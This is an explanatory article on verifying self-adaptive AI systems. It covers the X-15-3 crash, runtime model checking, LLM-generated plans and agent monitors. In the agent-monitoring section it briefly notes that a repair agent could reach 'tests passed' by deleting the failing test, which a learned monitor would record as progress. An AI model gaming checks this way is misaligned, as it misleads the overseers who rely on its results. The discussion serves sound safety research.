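# Assurance and verification of self-adaptive AI systems and systems of AI systems

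## Self-adaptive AI systems and what it means to assure them

A self-adaptive system changes its own behaviour or structure during operation, in response to changes in itself or its surroundings. A self-adaptive AI system may switch between components, adjust numerical parameters, keep learning from new data or rewrite parts of its own code. Assurance is justified confidence, based on argument and evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Engineers gather most of that evidence before release, through testing and proof. For ordinary software, much of the evidence remains useful after release because the software stays the same. A system that can change itself may come to differ from the version that engineers tested.

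The problem is older than modern AI. An early case is a 1960s research aircraft whose controller used circuitry to adjust one number for each axis of rotation and had no learned component.

### The loss of the X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space between 1959 and 1968. To decide how far to move the control surfaces, its controller multiplied the difference between the rotation rate the pilot asked for and the actual rate by a factor called the gain. The gain must be high in thin air at high altitude, where the surfaces have little effect, but the same gain overcorrects in dense air and makes the aircraft oscillate. On two of the three aircraft, the pilot selected the gains. The third, the X-15-3, carried the MH-96, a Honeywell controller that set its own gains.

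NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the X-15's MH-96 controller found a suitable gain without measuring air conditions. The controller raised the gain until its control loop was almost unstable. A filter isolated oscillation in a narrow frequency band, and the controller cut the gain when the oscillation's amplitude exceeded a preset level. The system had a good flight record. In *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, Thompson and Welsh report two persistent failures in 65 flights, each in a single axis.

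The pilot, Major Michael Adams, died on the 65th flight, on 15 November 1967. According to the timeline in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, the motor of an experiment in a wingtip pod began to arc one minute after launch. The electrical noise repeatedly drove the gains down. This also switched off the small rockets that steered the aircraft where the air was too thin for its control surfaces, because they came on automatically when the average gain reached 90 per cent and went off when it fell to 60. Adams was therefore without them for most of the flight above the atmosphere, and no cockpit indicator showed that they were off. He apparently misread a display, turned the aircraft until it flew sideways, and went into a spin at about 240,000 feet.

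During the spin, the gains failed in the other direction, climbing to their maximum because the pilot's large commands and the fast rotation masked the small oscillation that should have brought them down. The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet and fell into denser air with the pitch gain still too high. Its tail surfaces swung back and forth as fast as they could move, 26 degrees per second. Adams lost control of roll as well as pitch, because the same surfaces controlled both. The aircraft began to break up seventeen seconds after the tail surfaces started swinging.

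Orr and VanZwieten, in *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles*, later also attributed the fault to electrical saturation in the analogue circuit, which disabled the gain adjustment whenever commands were large. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reconstructed the crash rather differently in a 2008 conference paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*. They simulated the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface, and reproduced the drift in heading, the spin and the oscillating gains, but not the recovery from the spin. They worked from the radio transcript and wrote that recorded flight data was not available, although Thompson and Welsh had published a time history of the flight that includes the pitch gain. The simulation shows one set of conditions that would have been enough to cause a crash of this kind, but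 it is weaker evidence about what happened in 1967. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), the same three engineers wrote only that an interplay of controller and aircraft might have led to the instability.

Thompson and Welsh neither blamed the loss on adaptation alone nor absolved it. They wrote that "the system functioned as designed", but that the design did not account for that combination of conditions and pilot response. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the first and only aerospace accident with loss of crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. NASA describes two earlier flights on which the same kind of saturation left the airplane briefly uncontrollable in roll. Dozens of good flights had built confidence in the controller without testing it in the state it reached after the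 spin.

### What counts as self-adaptation

An early definition of a self-adaptive system, repeated in a 1971 NASA report, requires that the system change its parameters "through an internal process of measurement, evaluation, and adjustment". *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (Sartaj, Esterle and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider definition that covers any system that autonomously adjusts its behaviour to changes in its environment or internal state.

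Ordinary automation falls outside both because it reacts to its surroundings without changing how it reacts. The other two X-15s also damped unwanted rotation automatically, but the pilot set the gain and the system did not change it. The boundary is not sharp, and a controller that looks up its gain in a table by airspeed is close to it. For assurance, the useful test is probably whether engineers could list every setting beforehand and try each one.

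Offline retraining also changes a system, but not while it is working. A company that retrains a model on last month's data and ships the result roughly follows the general software maintenance routine described in *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* (Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2012). Developers analyse and schedule the change, make it, run regression tests (which check that what used to work still works) and redeploy. Somebody can examine the new version before anyone relies on it. Self-adaptation removes that opportunity, or limits it to the checks a program can run by itself in the time available.

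Self-modification is the most extreme form of self-adaptation, in which a system changes its own code or the rules by which it adapts. The MH-96 could adjust its gains between a fixed minimum and maximum, but it could not alter the circuit that adjusted them. A system that can rewrite its equivalent of that circuit has no such fixed part unless its designers supply one, such as an update gate that accepts or rejects each proposed change.

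### The adaptation loop

Most descriptions of self-adaptive systems use the MAPE-K control loop, in which the system monitors, analyses, plans and executes using shared knowledge. Calinescu and colleagues illustrate it with a medical-assistance service. The service sends a patient's data to an outside provider for analysis. Depending on the result, it changes the patient's drugs, raises an alarm through a second provider, or does nothing. The patient can also raise an alarm directly.

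One requirement is that a call to the analysis provider should end in a failed alarm with a probability of at most 0.005. In the example 12 per cent of completed analyses call for an alarm, the alarm provider fails 4 per cent of the time, and the analysis itself fails 0.15 per cent of the time. The probability of a failed alarm after a call for analysis is therefore

(1 − 0.0015) × 0.12 × 0.04 ≈ 0.0048,

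which is just inside the limit. Now suppose the alarm provider gets worse.

- **Monitor.** A program records how each call turns out and updates its estimate of the alarm provider's failure rate, which climbs from 0.04 to 0.05.
- **Analyse.** With the new estimate the probability comes to about 0.0060, which breaks the requirement.
- **Plan.** The program looks through other alarm providers. One with a failure rate of 0.03 would bring the figure down to 0.0036. The planner also has to check the remaining requirements, among them a ceiling on the expected cost of each request.
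- **Execute.** The service sends its alarms to the new provider.

All four stages of the loop share its knowledge, a model that contains the steps of the service, the current estimates and the requirements. Sartaj and colleagues describe an extended version, MAPLE-K, which adds a "Legitimate" stage between planning and execution. In this stage, the system verifies and validates the plan's safety before acting on it.

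The same stages are recognisable in the MH-96. Its filter monitored the oscillation, a comparison with a reference voltage handled analysis and planning, and small motors turned the gain up or down. Its knowledge was little more than a frequency band and a reference level. In the spin, monitoring failed because the filter no longer passed on the oscillation. The rest of the loop responded correctly for an aircraft that was not oscillating.

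### Specification, environment and requirements

What does it take for such a system to be right? Calinescu and colleagues start from a distinction by the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson between the machine, which engineers build, and the world, in which people want something to happen. Requirements R describe the wanted effects in the world. The specification S describes what the machine must do where it meets the world. Between them stand the environment assumptions D, statements about the world that must hold for a guarantee to apply. The system is adequate when

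S, D ⊨ R.

The sign ⊨ means "entail", meaning that R holds in every case where S and D both hold. In the medical example, S is the workflow and the choice of providers, D is the list of failure rates and costs, and R includes the limit of 0.005.

A change in any of the three can break the relation. If a faulty update makes the service drop every alarm that arrives during a drug change, the running program no longer satisfies S, and a proof about S no longer applies to it. If the alarm provider's failure rate rises to 0.05, the unchanged program still satisfies S, but D has become false and patients are less safe. If the hospital decides that 0.005 was too lax and lowers the limit to 0.004, a service that scores 0.0048 now fails, even though nothing in the machine or its surroundings has changed. Calinescu and colleagues reserve the term "self-adaptive" for software meant to keep the relation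 true as D changes. A system that responds by changing S has to establish the entailment again for the new S.

On the X-15-3, the trouble came from D. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* (2015) reports that the wingtip experiment had flown on another aircraft without problems, and that staff assumed it would be safe in all flight environments. They lacked the original specifications for its motor and did not know that the motor would generate high voltages. According to Barshi and colleagues, one latent cause was that managers did not require environmental testing of equipment they did not consider critical to flight. The controller was also designed on the assumption that a dangerous oscillation would always show up in the filtered signal.

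The relation also distinguishes verification from validation, terms that people often use interchangeably. Verification shows that a system, or a model of it, meets a stated specification, for example by proving that S and D entail R. Validation shows that the specification and the system meet the real need in the real environment, which includes checking whether D is true and whether R is what people want. Assurance needs both, plus an argument that connects them to a particular use.

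The 2008 paper by Dydek and colleagues shows how much verification and validation can differ. They designed a replacement for the MH-96 with a mathematical guarantee of stability. It survived the 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in simulation, and they concluded that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with such a controller. The work is valuable as verification because the MH-96 had no comparable proof. The conclusion about the flights is a validation claim, and the evidence for it is thin. The guarantee accounts for a limit on how far a control surface can travel, but in 1967 the surfaces reached a limit on how fast they could move. The simulation also did not include a pilot misreading a display.

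### Re-verifying, monitoring and intervening

Three activities that take place during operation are easy to confuse, partly because one product may do all of them.

Re-verifying a model means using the latest estimates to recompute whether the requirements still hold across every run the model allows. For systems with random failures, the usual tool is probabilistic model checking, which computes the exact probability of a stated event from a probabilistic model. Re-verification can give warning before the harm has occurred. For example, if a patient presses the alarm button and the call fails, the 0.005 limit doesn't cover that failure, because no analysis came before it. But the failure raises the estimated failure rate, and the recomputed probability may now exceed the limit. Calinescu and colleagues call this a predicted violation, as opposed to a detected one.

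Monitoring a single execution means checking what the system is doing now against a rule, such as "every alarm reaches a nurse within thirty seconds". The check doesn't need a model of failure rates, so errors in such a model can't affect the result. But the monitor covers only the current run, so it can detect that an alarm was late but can't estimate the probability that the next one will be late.

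Intervening means changing what happens, by blocking an action, altering it, or handing over to a fallback controller. A monitor that isn't linked to an intervention only produces a record. On the last flight of the X-15-3, ground control had plenty of evidence of trouble but did not abort. The telemetry turned erratic a minute after launch. The flight controller acknowledged a report of malfunction lights from the pilot, Adams, but still told him he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before Adams reported a spin. Barshi and colleagues judge, with the benefit of hindsight, that ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it when the malfunctions became clear.

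An automatic intervention can also be wrong. The MH-96 had a circuit to detect a failed gyroscope, the sensor that measures rotation. About ten seconds into the spin, the yaw rate passed 20 degrees per second, and the circuit disconnected a gyroscope that was measuring a real spin. The check ran correctly, but the response removed damping when the aircraft needed it. Evidence that a monitor detects what it should therefore does not show that the action it triggers is safe.

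### Three kinds of design

How much of S, D and R an engineer can write down depends on how the system adapts.

Some systems reason over an explicit model, as the medical service does. The engineer of such a system cannot test the one configuration that will run, because the planner may choose any of several. She still has S and R in writing, and D as a list of quantities to estimate. She can also limit in advance how far adaptation may go. Orr and VanZwieten did this in a successor to the MH-96 for large rockets. A conventional controller still steers the rocket, and the adaptive part multiplies its output by a factor that must stay between set limits. In their example, a rocket that behaves as predicted stays stable until the gain is about doubled, so the factor ranges from 0.5 to 2. The adaptive part therefore cannot compensate for a failure that needs a larger correction. *Path to First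 Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, by VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, describes how NASA brought the method to its Space Launch System for the Artemis I mission.

Other systems learn their behaviour from data, and they also lack a complete written specification S. Nobody can state in full what makes an image show a pedestrian, which is why engineers train a network to recognise one. An engineer can run the learned component as often as she likes, but she has no complete S to compare its behaviour with. The assumptions are also harder to list, since one of them is that the data in use resembles the training data. Drift, a change over time in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and right answers, can make that assumption false without any visible fault. If the component keeps learning in use, its behaviour changes as well as the data.

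When several systems interact, the engineer loses control over the surroundings. The other systems are part of each system's D, and their owners may change them without notice. Suppose several hospitals run the medical service, and all of their planners correctly find that the same alarm provider has the lowest failure rate. Each planner's calculation is sound only if the other hospitals don't switch providers. When they all switch to the same one, it overloads, and the failure rate they relied on is no longer accurate.

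Current systems mix the three. The robots that Sartaj and colleagues describe combine machine learning with explicit models, and they may meet other robots with different capabilities and goals in settings where no central controller observes the whole system. In such a robot, the error rate of a learned camera system becomes one of the assumptions in D for the route planner. A proof about the planner then depends on an estimate of that error rate, which comes from test data that may no longer match the conditions the robot operates in.

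## Re-verifying a model of the system while it runs

A self-adaptive system that uses an explicit model can repeat its safety calculation whenever an estimate changes. Calinescu and colleagues call this quantitative verification at runtime. Their example, a medical-assistance service, is small enough to work through by hand.

### The medical service as a Markov chain

The model is a discrete-time Markov chain. It has a finite set of states and, for each state, the probabilities of where the system goes next, which add up to 1. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the system got there. In the medical service, let y be the probability that an analysis fails and x the probability that an alarm fails. As before, a successful analysis leads to an alarm with probability 0.12.

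Engineers write the requirements in a logic that a program can check. In probabilistic computation tree logic, the limit on failed alarms is

analysis-service ⇒ P≤0.005 [ ¬request U failed-alarm ],

where U means "until". Whenever the service calls the analysis provider, the probability of reaching a failed alarm before the next request must be at most 0.005. Two further requirements limit the chance that any provider ever fails (0.14) and the expected cost of a request (10 units).

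A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM or Storm computes such probabilities by solving equations over the whole chain. Here only one path leads from the analysis to a failed alarm, so the answer is a product:

(1 − y) × 0.12 × x.

With x = 0.04 and y = 0.0015, the result is 0.0048, just under the limit of 0.005. At the same y, the result exceeds the limit when x rises above 0.005 / (0.9985 × 0.12), or about 0.0417, so the alarm provider can get only slightly worse before that happens.

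### Updating a failure rate

Nobody can observe x directly. The system records calls that succeed or fail, and Bayes' rule turns them into an estimate. The engineer starts from a prior, which expresses what she believes before the new data and how firmly. Suppose her prior for the alarm provider is worth 20 failures in 500 calls, a rate of 0.04, and the system then records 7 failures in 100 calls. With the usual prior for yes-or-no events, the update pools the counts:

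(20 + 7) / (500 + 100) = 0.045.

The estimate x = 0.045 is a weighted average, with five-sixths of the weight on the prior's 0.04 and one-sixth on the observed 0.07. At this value, the probability of a failed alarm is 0.0054, which is over the limit, so the planner starts looking for another provider.

The new estimate is only weak evidence for switching. Its standard deviation is about 0.0085, and the critical value of 0.0417 is much less than one standard deviation away, so there is more than one chance in three that the true rate is still acceptable. Before the update, the estimate was 0.04 and the service passed, but there were already about two chances in five that the true rate was too high. A program that compares one estimate with one threshold returns only a yes or no in both cases, with no measure of this uncertainty.

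### Formulas computed in advance

A large model can take too long to solve again after every observation. Calinescu and colleagues describe one remedy: derive the formula (1 − y) × 0.12 × x once, before release, leaving x and y as symbols. This takes about as much computation as an ordinary check. Afterwards the system only has to substitute new values for x and y, which takes negligible time however large the model is.

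Engineers can also use the formula for sensitivity analysis, to find which estimates affect the result most. *Supporting self-adaptation via quantitative verification and sensitivity analysis at run time* (Filieri, Tamburrelli and Ghezzi, 2016) combines this kind of analysis with precomputed conditions. In the medical service, raising x by 0.01 adds about 0.0012 to the probability of a failed alarm. Raising y by the same amount lowers that probability slightly, because a failed analysis never leads to an alarm. With x at 0.045, the service would pass again if one analysis in ten failed (0.9 × 0.12 × 0.045 = 0.00486), although patients would be worse off. This is one reason the service also needs its limit on failures of any kind.

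A precomputed formula is valid only for the workflow it came from. If the planner adds a step, such as retrying a failed alarm with a second provider, a program has to derive a new formula. Calinescu and colleagues also describe an incremental method for re-verifying a model when its probabilities change. It divides the model into clusters in which every state can reach every other, and reuses earlier results for the clusters that a change does not affect. One implementation cut verification time by up to a factor of 100.

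### Rates given as ranges

A single estimate hides how little the system may know. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, replace it with an interval, and the model checker then returns an interval for each requirement. They use continuous-time Markov chains, in which every transition has a rate per unit of time. For an event that happens regularly, the updated rate is

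λ = t₀/(t₀ + t) × λ₀ + t/(t₀ + t) × n/t,

where n is the number of events in an observation time t, λ₀ is the prior rate, and t₀ is the length of observation that the prior is worth. Experts may disagree about λ₀ and t₀, so the method accepts a range for each and computes the lowest and highest λ that can result.

The same arithmetic works for the alarm provider. Suppose experts put its failure rate between 0.03 and 0.05 and give that estimate the same weight as 300 to 500 observed calls. After 7 failures in 100 calls, the estimated failure rate is between 0.037 and 0.055, and the probability of a failed alarm is between 0.0044 and 0.0066. The second interval contains the limit, so the check is inconclusive. A cautious planner would switch providers, but if switching is expensive, a planner might collect more data first.

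Events that have never happened need different treatment, because the result depends heavily on the prior. Zhao and colleagues ask experts for only a few confidence statements, then compute bounds that hold for every prior consistent with them. In their example, the experts are about 88 per cent confident that the rate of catastrophic damage is below roughly 10⁻⁸, with about 10 per cent on rates between that and 10⁻⁷ and the remaining 2 per cent on anything higher. The upper bound is finite because a very high rate would probably have caused damage already. After 1,000 time units without damage, their formula gives an upper bound of about 8 × 10⁻⁶. This is hundreds of times the rate the experts thought likely, and almost all of it comes from the 2 per cent they put on rates above 10⁻⁷.

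One test of runtime re-verification used a simulated underwater robot that inspected six mooring chains at a wind farm and cleaned those that needed it. The robot had to clean as many chains as possible while keeping the probability of catastrophic damage at or below 5 per cent and the expected energy use within what was left in the battery. Before every cleaning attempt, it checked again which plans met these two limits. At the third chain, all eight remaining plans passed before the first attempt. That attempt failed, which used energy and lowered the estimated reliability of cleaning, and seven plans then passed. After a second failure, five passed, and the third attempt succeeded. Later in the mission, the robot skipped a chain.

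The run shows that the whole cycle works in a simulator, but it does not test whether the intervals contain the true rates. The theorems do not guarantee this either. They bound the estimate over all priors that agree with the experts, so an interval can miss the true rate if the experts are wrong.

### Does the model behave like the system?

Calinescu and colleagues write that runtime verification can provide "irrefutable proof" that a reconfigured system meets its requirements. The proof itself covers only a model of the system, so the argument assumes that the model behaves like the system, that the model's parameters keep up with changes, and that the check finishes before the decision is due. If all three assumptions hold, every configuration the system adopts after a successful check meets its requirements.

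The first premise may fail because real systems have dependencies that the chain leaves out. A patient whose last analysis raised an alarm is probably more likely to need another, and a single outage may bring down two competing providers. Suppose the service retries each failed alarm with a second provider, and each provider fails 4 per cent of the time. Both fail on 0.16 per cent of alarms if their failures are independent, but on 4 per cent if they share a network and always fail together, in which case retrying doesn't help.

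Engineers can respond by adding states, such as one for a patient who has recently been ill, though this makes the model larger. They can also drop the assumption of independence. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) compute an upper bound on the probability that an agent violates a security policy. The bound holds regardless of correlations between the agent's uncertain parts, such as a detector that sometimes misses personal data. For the two alarm providers, such a bound would be 4 per cent. On benchmarks for agents that use terminals and software tools, the method balanced security and usefulness better than earlier work. It still depends on having the right failure rate for each part, and it does not cover events left out of the policy.

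### Do the estimates keep up?

A strong prior makes an estimate stable but slow to change. If the alarm provider's true failure rate rises from 0.04 to 0.045, a system whose prior is worth 500 calls needs about 265 more calls, on average, before its estimate passes the critical value. A system with a record of 50,000 calls needs about 26,000 more, and the service breaks its requirement throughout that time. Drift makes the estimate even less reliable, because the older calls describe the provider as it was before it changed.

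The standard response is to give old observations less weight, as one of the learning methods cited by Calinescu and colleagues does. But discounting them too quickly causes false alarms. If only the last 100 calls counted, five failures would break the limit, and a provider with a steady failure rate of 0.04 has five or more in over a third of such windows. Intervals show this trade-off but do not remove it. How fast a system can learn depends on how often the event occurs, and learning about rare failures is usually too slow to rely on.

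### Does the check finish in time?

Precomputed formulas make it faster to check one configuration, but a planner may have thousands to compare. Quin, Weyns and Gheibi (2023), in *Reducing Large Adaptation Spaces in Self-Adaptive Systems Using Machine Learning*, train a model to predict which configurations are worth checking and send only those to the verifier. In a sensor network and a service-based system, this cut decision time by more than 90 per cent, with a negligible effect on how well the systems met their goals.

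The learner can discard a good option, though, so the planner's guarantee changes. Gheibi, Weyns and Quin (2021), in *On the Impact of Applying Machine Learning*, worked out how for a sensor network that should lose as few data packets as possible. A linear regression predicts the packet loss of every configuration, and the planner keeps those below a cut-off. A statistical model checker, which estimates probabilities from repeated simulation, then examines the ones that remain. For any single option, the checker's result is as good as before, within κ of the true value with confidence 1 − α. The claim that the planner has found the best option is weaker. The gap between the chosen option and the best one is at most

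√(r + δ′) + κ,

where r is the regression's mean squared error on its training data and δ′ allows for larger errors on new data. This holds with probability at least

(1 − η)(1 − α)²(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ).

Here η is a risk level that the designer chooses, n is the number of options nearly as good as the best, and p is the estimated chance that the learner keeps any one of them. In the paper's worked example, there are 25 such options, the typical prediction error is 5 points, and the best predicted loss is 7 per cent. With a cut-off of 10 per cent, the last factor is above 0.99. With a cut-off of 8 per cent, it drops to 0.93, although the paper gives 0.96.

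The network in the experiment had 4,096 possible configurations. Over 200 rounds of adaptation, the first 30 of them for training, the chosen option lost between 0 and 10.4 percentage points more packets than the best one, with an average of 2.1 points. The theorem's guarantee is much weaker. With α = 0.1, as in the experiment, the guaranteed probability cannot exceed 0.81. If every option in the 30 training rounds counts as a training example and packet loss can range from 0 to 100 per cent, the bound on the gap is more than 30 points. The measured gaps are more informative, but they come from a single network.

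Letting a learner narrow the options does less harm when the goal is to meet a fixed limit, such as 0.005 for failed alarms, than when it is to find the best option. An option that passes an exact check meets the limit even if the learner discarded a better one. If the learner discards every acceptable option, however, the planner needs a fallback.

### Plans written by language models

*Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey and roadmap first published in 2024, lists uses for language models at every stage of the adaptation loop, from parsing logs and predicting events to planning and building system models. A model checker can reject a bad plan written by a language model, but it cannot detect a mistake in a system model written by one, because it checks every plan against that same model.

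*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write plans. In the main test, a simulated robot must visit three goals on a grid in order while avoiding a moving obstacle. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7 and slips to each side with probability 0.15. The robot must reach each goal with probability at least 0.8 and avoid the obstacle on the way to each goal with probability at least 0.7. The language model writes an ordered list of rules. For example, one rule allows any move that brings the robot closer to its goal without risking a slip onto the obstacle's path. PRISM then computes the worst result that the rules permit.

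If the rules fall short, the language model gets a report on where runs tend to fail, which rule applied there, and how risky each move was. One early list of rules avoided the obstacle with a probability of 0.187. The report identified a rule that allowed a move with a 15 per cent risk of collision, and the language model next added a condition that ruled out risky moves. A separate program then tries small edits to the best lists. Before each run, the system checks its stored lists against the new map and deploys one only if it passes.

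Lists generated by Claude Haiku 5.5 passed on 91 per cent of new random grids and 89 per cent of new grids with a regular layout, including grids larger than any in training. The best alternative, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, passed on 77 and 60 per cent. The language model's first attempts passed on only 76 and 43 per cent, so much of the gain came from the later steps. Checking a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds, against 808 seconds to generate a new one. Generating a list took longer than having PRISM compute a new strategy for a single map, so a list saves time only after it has been used on about nine maps of 10 × 10 cells or three of 14 × 14.

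In Pac-Man, no list passed at game lengths above 20. At length 50, the limit was only 0.009 above the best achievable result, so a controller had to be almost perfect. When nothing passes, the system postpones the run by default, so a failure by the language model causes a delay but does not put an unchecked plan into use. Arya and colleagues assume exact models, and their guarantees hold only for those models. In a real building, the slip probability of 0.15 would be an estimate, subject to the problems described above.

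The checks in *POLARIS* (Pandey, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) are much weaker. The system uses a language model to plan, a simple rule-based controller for emergencies, and a second language model that revises the planner's instructions and thresholds based on experience. A verifier checks plans before they are executed. The design allows the verifier to be a full model checker, but in the experiments it checked only fixed limits, such as a maximum of three servers, and could not compute how likely a plan was to cause slow responses.

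Pandey and colleagues tested the system on a simulated website that can add servers or leave out optional content when traffic rises. Utility is a combined score for the whole run:

| Controller | Late responses (%) | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| PLA-SDP | 0.0 | 4,089 |
| Thallium | 0.3 | 4,659 |
| PLA | 0.6 | 5,306 |
| Cobra | 3.3 | 5,378 |
| POLARIS with GPT-5 | 6.2 | 5,445 |
| Simple reactive rules (better of two) | 28.8 | 2,647 |

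POLARIS had the highest utility, by about 1 per cent, but with two of the four language models tested it scored below both Cobra and PLA. It had fewer late responses than the two sets of simple rules but more than the other four controllers, although Pandey and colleagues write that it kept response-time violations lower than the baselines did. The planner was instructed never to violate the response-time target, but an instruction in a prompt cannot replace a check. The result is still impressive for a system that needs little modelling in advance, and it may suit a website, where a late page does little harm. A medical alarm would need the stronger kind of verifier that the design allows for.

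### An agent that comes without a model

All of these methods start from a hand-written model of the system, which an AI agent built on a large language model does not have. Its developers can list the tools it may use but not how likely it is to choose each one, and these probabilities may change with a new prompt or a new version of the language model.

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) builds a model from the agent's observed behavior. The developer defines the states and actions. A monitor translates each tool call into a move from one state to another, and a second program estimates probabilities from how often each move occurs. The result is a Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain with a choice of actions in each state. The model checker Storm checks it at intervals, and the system can warn a person or trigger an automatic response when a result crosses a threshold.

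Koohestani's example is RepairAgent, a program that fixes software bugs with 14 tools. In the learned model, the agent might search the code 75 per cent of the time after forming a hypothesis about a bug, and look for similar function calls the other 25 per cent. Storm can use such a model to compute the expected number of steps to completion, and a very high number is a sign that the agent is stuck in a loop. Koohestani presents this as a proof of concept and gives no figures on how accurate the predictions are.

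Koohestani uses the maximum probability of success to predict whether the agent will fix the bug, but in a Markov decision process that maximum assumes the best choice of action in every state. A forecast has to account for how often the agent actually chooses each action. Suppose that searching the code leads to a fix 40 per cent of the time and looking for similar calls does so 80 per cent of the time. The maximum is then 80 per cent, but an agent that searches the code three times out of four and looks for similar calls otherwise succeeds only half the time.

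*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns an ordinary Markov chain from recorded runs, so the probabilities already reflect the agent's choices. During a new run, the monitor computes the chance that the agent will stay safe from its current state and intervenes when that chance falls below a threshold. In simulated driving, it warned of traffic violations and collisions up to 15.8 seconds ahead, at a threshold that produced no false alarms. In household tasks, intervening by prompting the agent again reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent and preserved 80 per cent of task completions. A stricter setting that halted the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94 per cent but left more tasks unfinished. Each check took about a tenth of a second or less.

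These results make a learned model credible as an early-warning system, but they fall well short of the guarantee in the medical example, where engineers knew every path by which an alarm could fail. An agent's model contains only the paths that the agent has taken or that somebody thought to allow for. If the program simply counts moves, any move not yet observed gets a probability of zero. Wang and colleagues avoid this by adding a small constant to the count of every move that the domain permits, but the probability of a rare and dangerous move then depends largely on the constant. Even after 300 runs without a given failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1 per cent.

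The choice of states can also hide a failure. *AgentGuard* gives "tests passed" as an example of a state, but an agent can reach it either by fixing the bug or by deleting the test that exposed it. Both would register as progress in the learned model. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of how to validate AI agents, classifies AgentGuard as a local monitoring tool and finds that most monitoring work does not connect requirements, through simulation, to evidence collected in use. For a repair agent, that connection would have to start with a requirement that the original tests still exist.

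## What can be proved about a learned component

An engineer who claims to have verified a neural network may mean any of three things. Suppose the network processes a car's camera images and reports pedestrians to a braking controller. She may mean she has proved that the network gives the same answer for every image very close to a certain photograph. She may mean she has shown that the whole car, including the network, controller and brakes, stops in time in at least 99.9 per cent of encounters. Or she may mean that the network reports a pedestrian whenever one is in view.

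One of these claims can easily hold without the others. A network that never reports a pedestrian gives the same answer for all nearby images, but it is useless. A car may still be safe if its network misses a pedestrian in one frame, provided the next frame arrives in time. A car with worn brakes can be unsafe even if its perception is perfect.

### Robustness around one input

The claim about nearby images is called local robustness, and researchers study it more than any other property of networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, define it for an example x₀ whose correct class is c. The network must assign class c to every input x with

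‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε.

For images, the distance is usually the largest change in any single colour value. With ε = 2/255, each value can move up to two steps in either direction on a scale from 0 to 255. Testing cannot cover even this small region, because a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and five possible settings for each give more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ images.

A verifier tries to prove that the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, stays above zero across a whole range of inputs. The basic technique, bound propagation, takes that range through the network layer by layer and computes limits that the true values cannot exceed.

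A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show how this works:

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, x − 0.5), margin m = 0.25 + a − 2b.

The function max(0, ·) is the ReLU, a common building block of neural networks. Let x₀ = 0 and ε = 1, so x runs from −1 to 1. The true minimum of m on this range is 0.25, so the network is robust there.

The crudest method, interval arithmetic, treats the two neurons separately. Since a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 0 and 0.5, m is at least 0.25 + 0 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.75. This bound is correct but too low to prove anything, because it combines a = 0 with b = 0.5, and no single x produces both.

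Linear bounds keep track of x. Over the whole range, b never rises above the line 0.25(x + 1), and a never falls below the line 0.5x. Therefore

m ≥ 0.25 + 0.5x − 0.5(x + 1) = −0.25,

which is closer but still not above zero. Any slope between 0 and 1 would give a valid line under a, and in this example 0.5 is the best choice, while 0 or 1 would lead back to −0.75. A method called α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically.

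Branch-and-bound then splits the problem at a neuron. If x is negative, both neurons output 0 and m is 0.25. If x is zero or more, a equals x and b is at most 0.5x, so m is at least 0.25 + x − 2 × 0.5x = 0.25. The margin is above zero in both branches, which completes the proof. With ε = 1.3, the search would find a counterexample, because the margin at x = 1.3 is −0.05.

One split was enough here, but n undecided neurons can require up to 2ⁿ branches. The problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and verifiers that always reach an answer can take exponential time in the worst case. Verifiers that only propagate bounds are faster, but they sometimes return "unknown".

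### The 2026 competition

For years the standard test for verification tools was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the positions and motion of the aircraft. The original proof attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. ACAS Xu is now mostly of historical interest. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 properties in the test, with a limit of 116 seconds per property, and found that 139 hold and 47 do not.

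That result comes from VNN-COMP, an annual contest for verification tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. A simple baseline, which searches for a counterexample and then propagates bounds without branching, solved 46 per cent.

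The winner's results on some of the benchmarks show how much the difficulty varies:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filters (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Indoor object recognition (MetaRoom) | 0.5–7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
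| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

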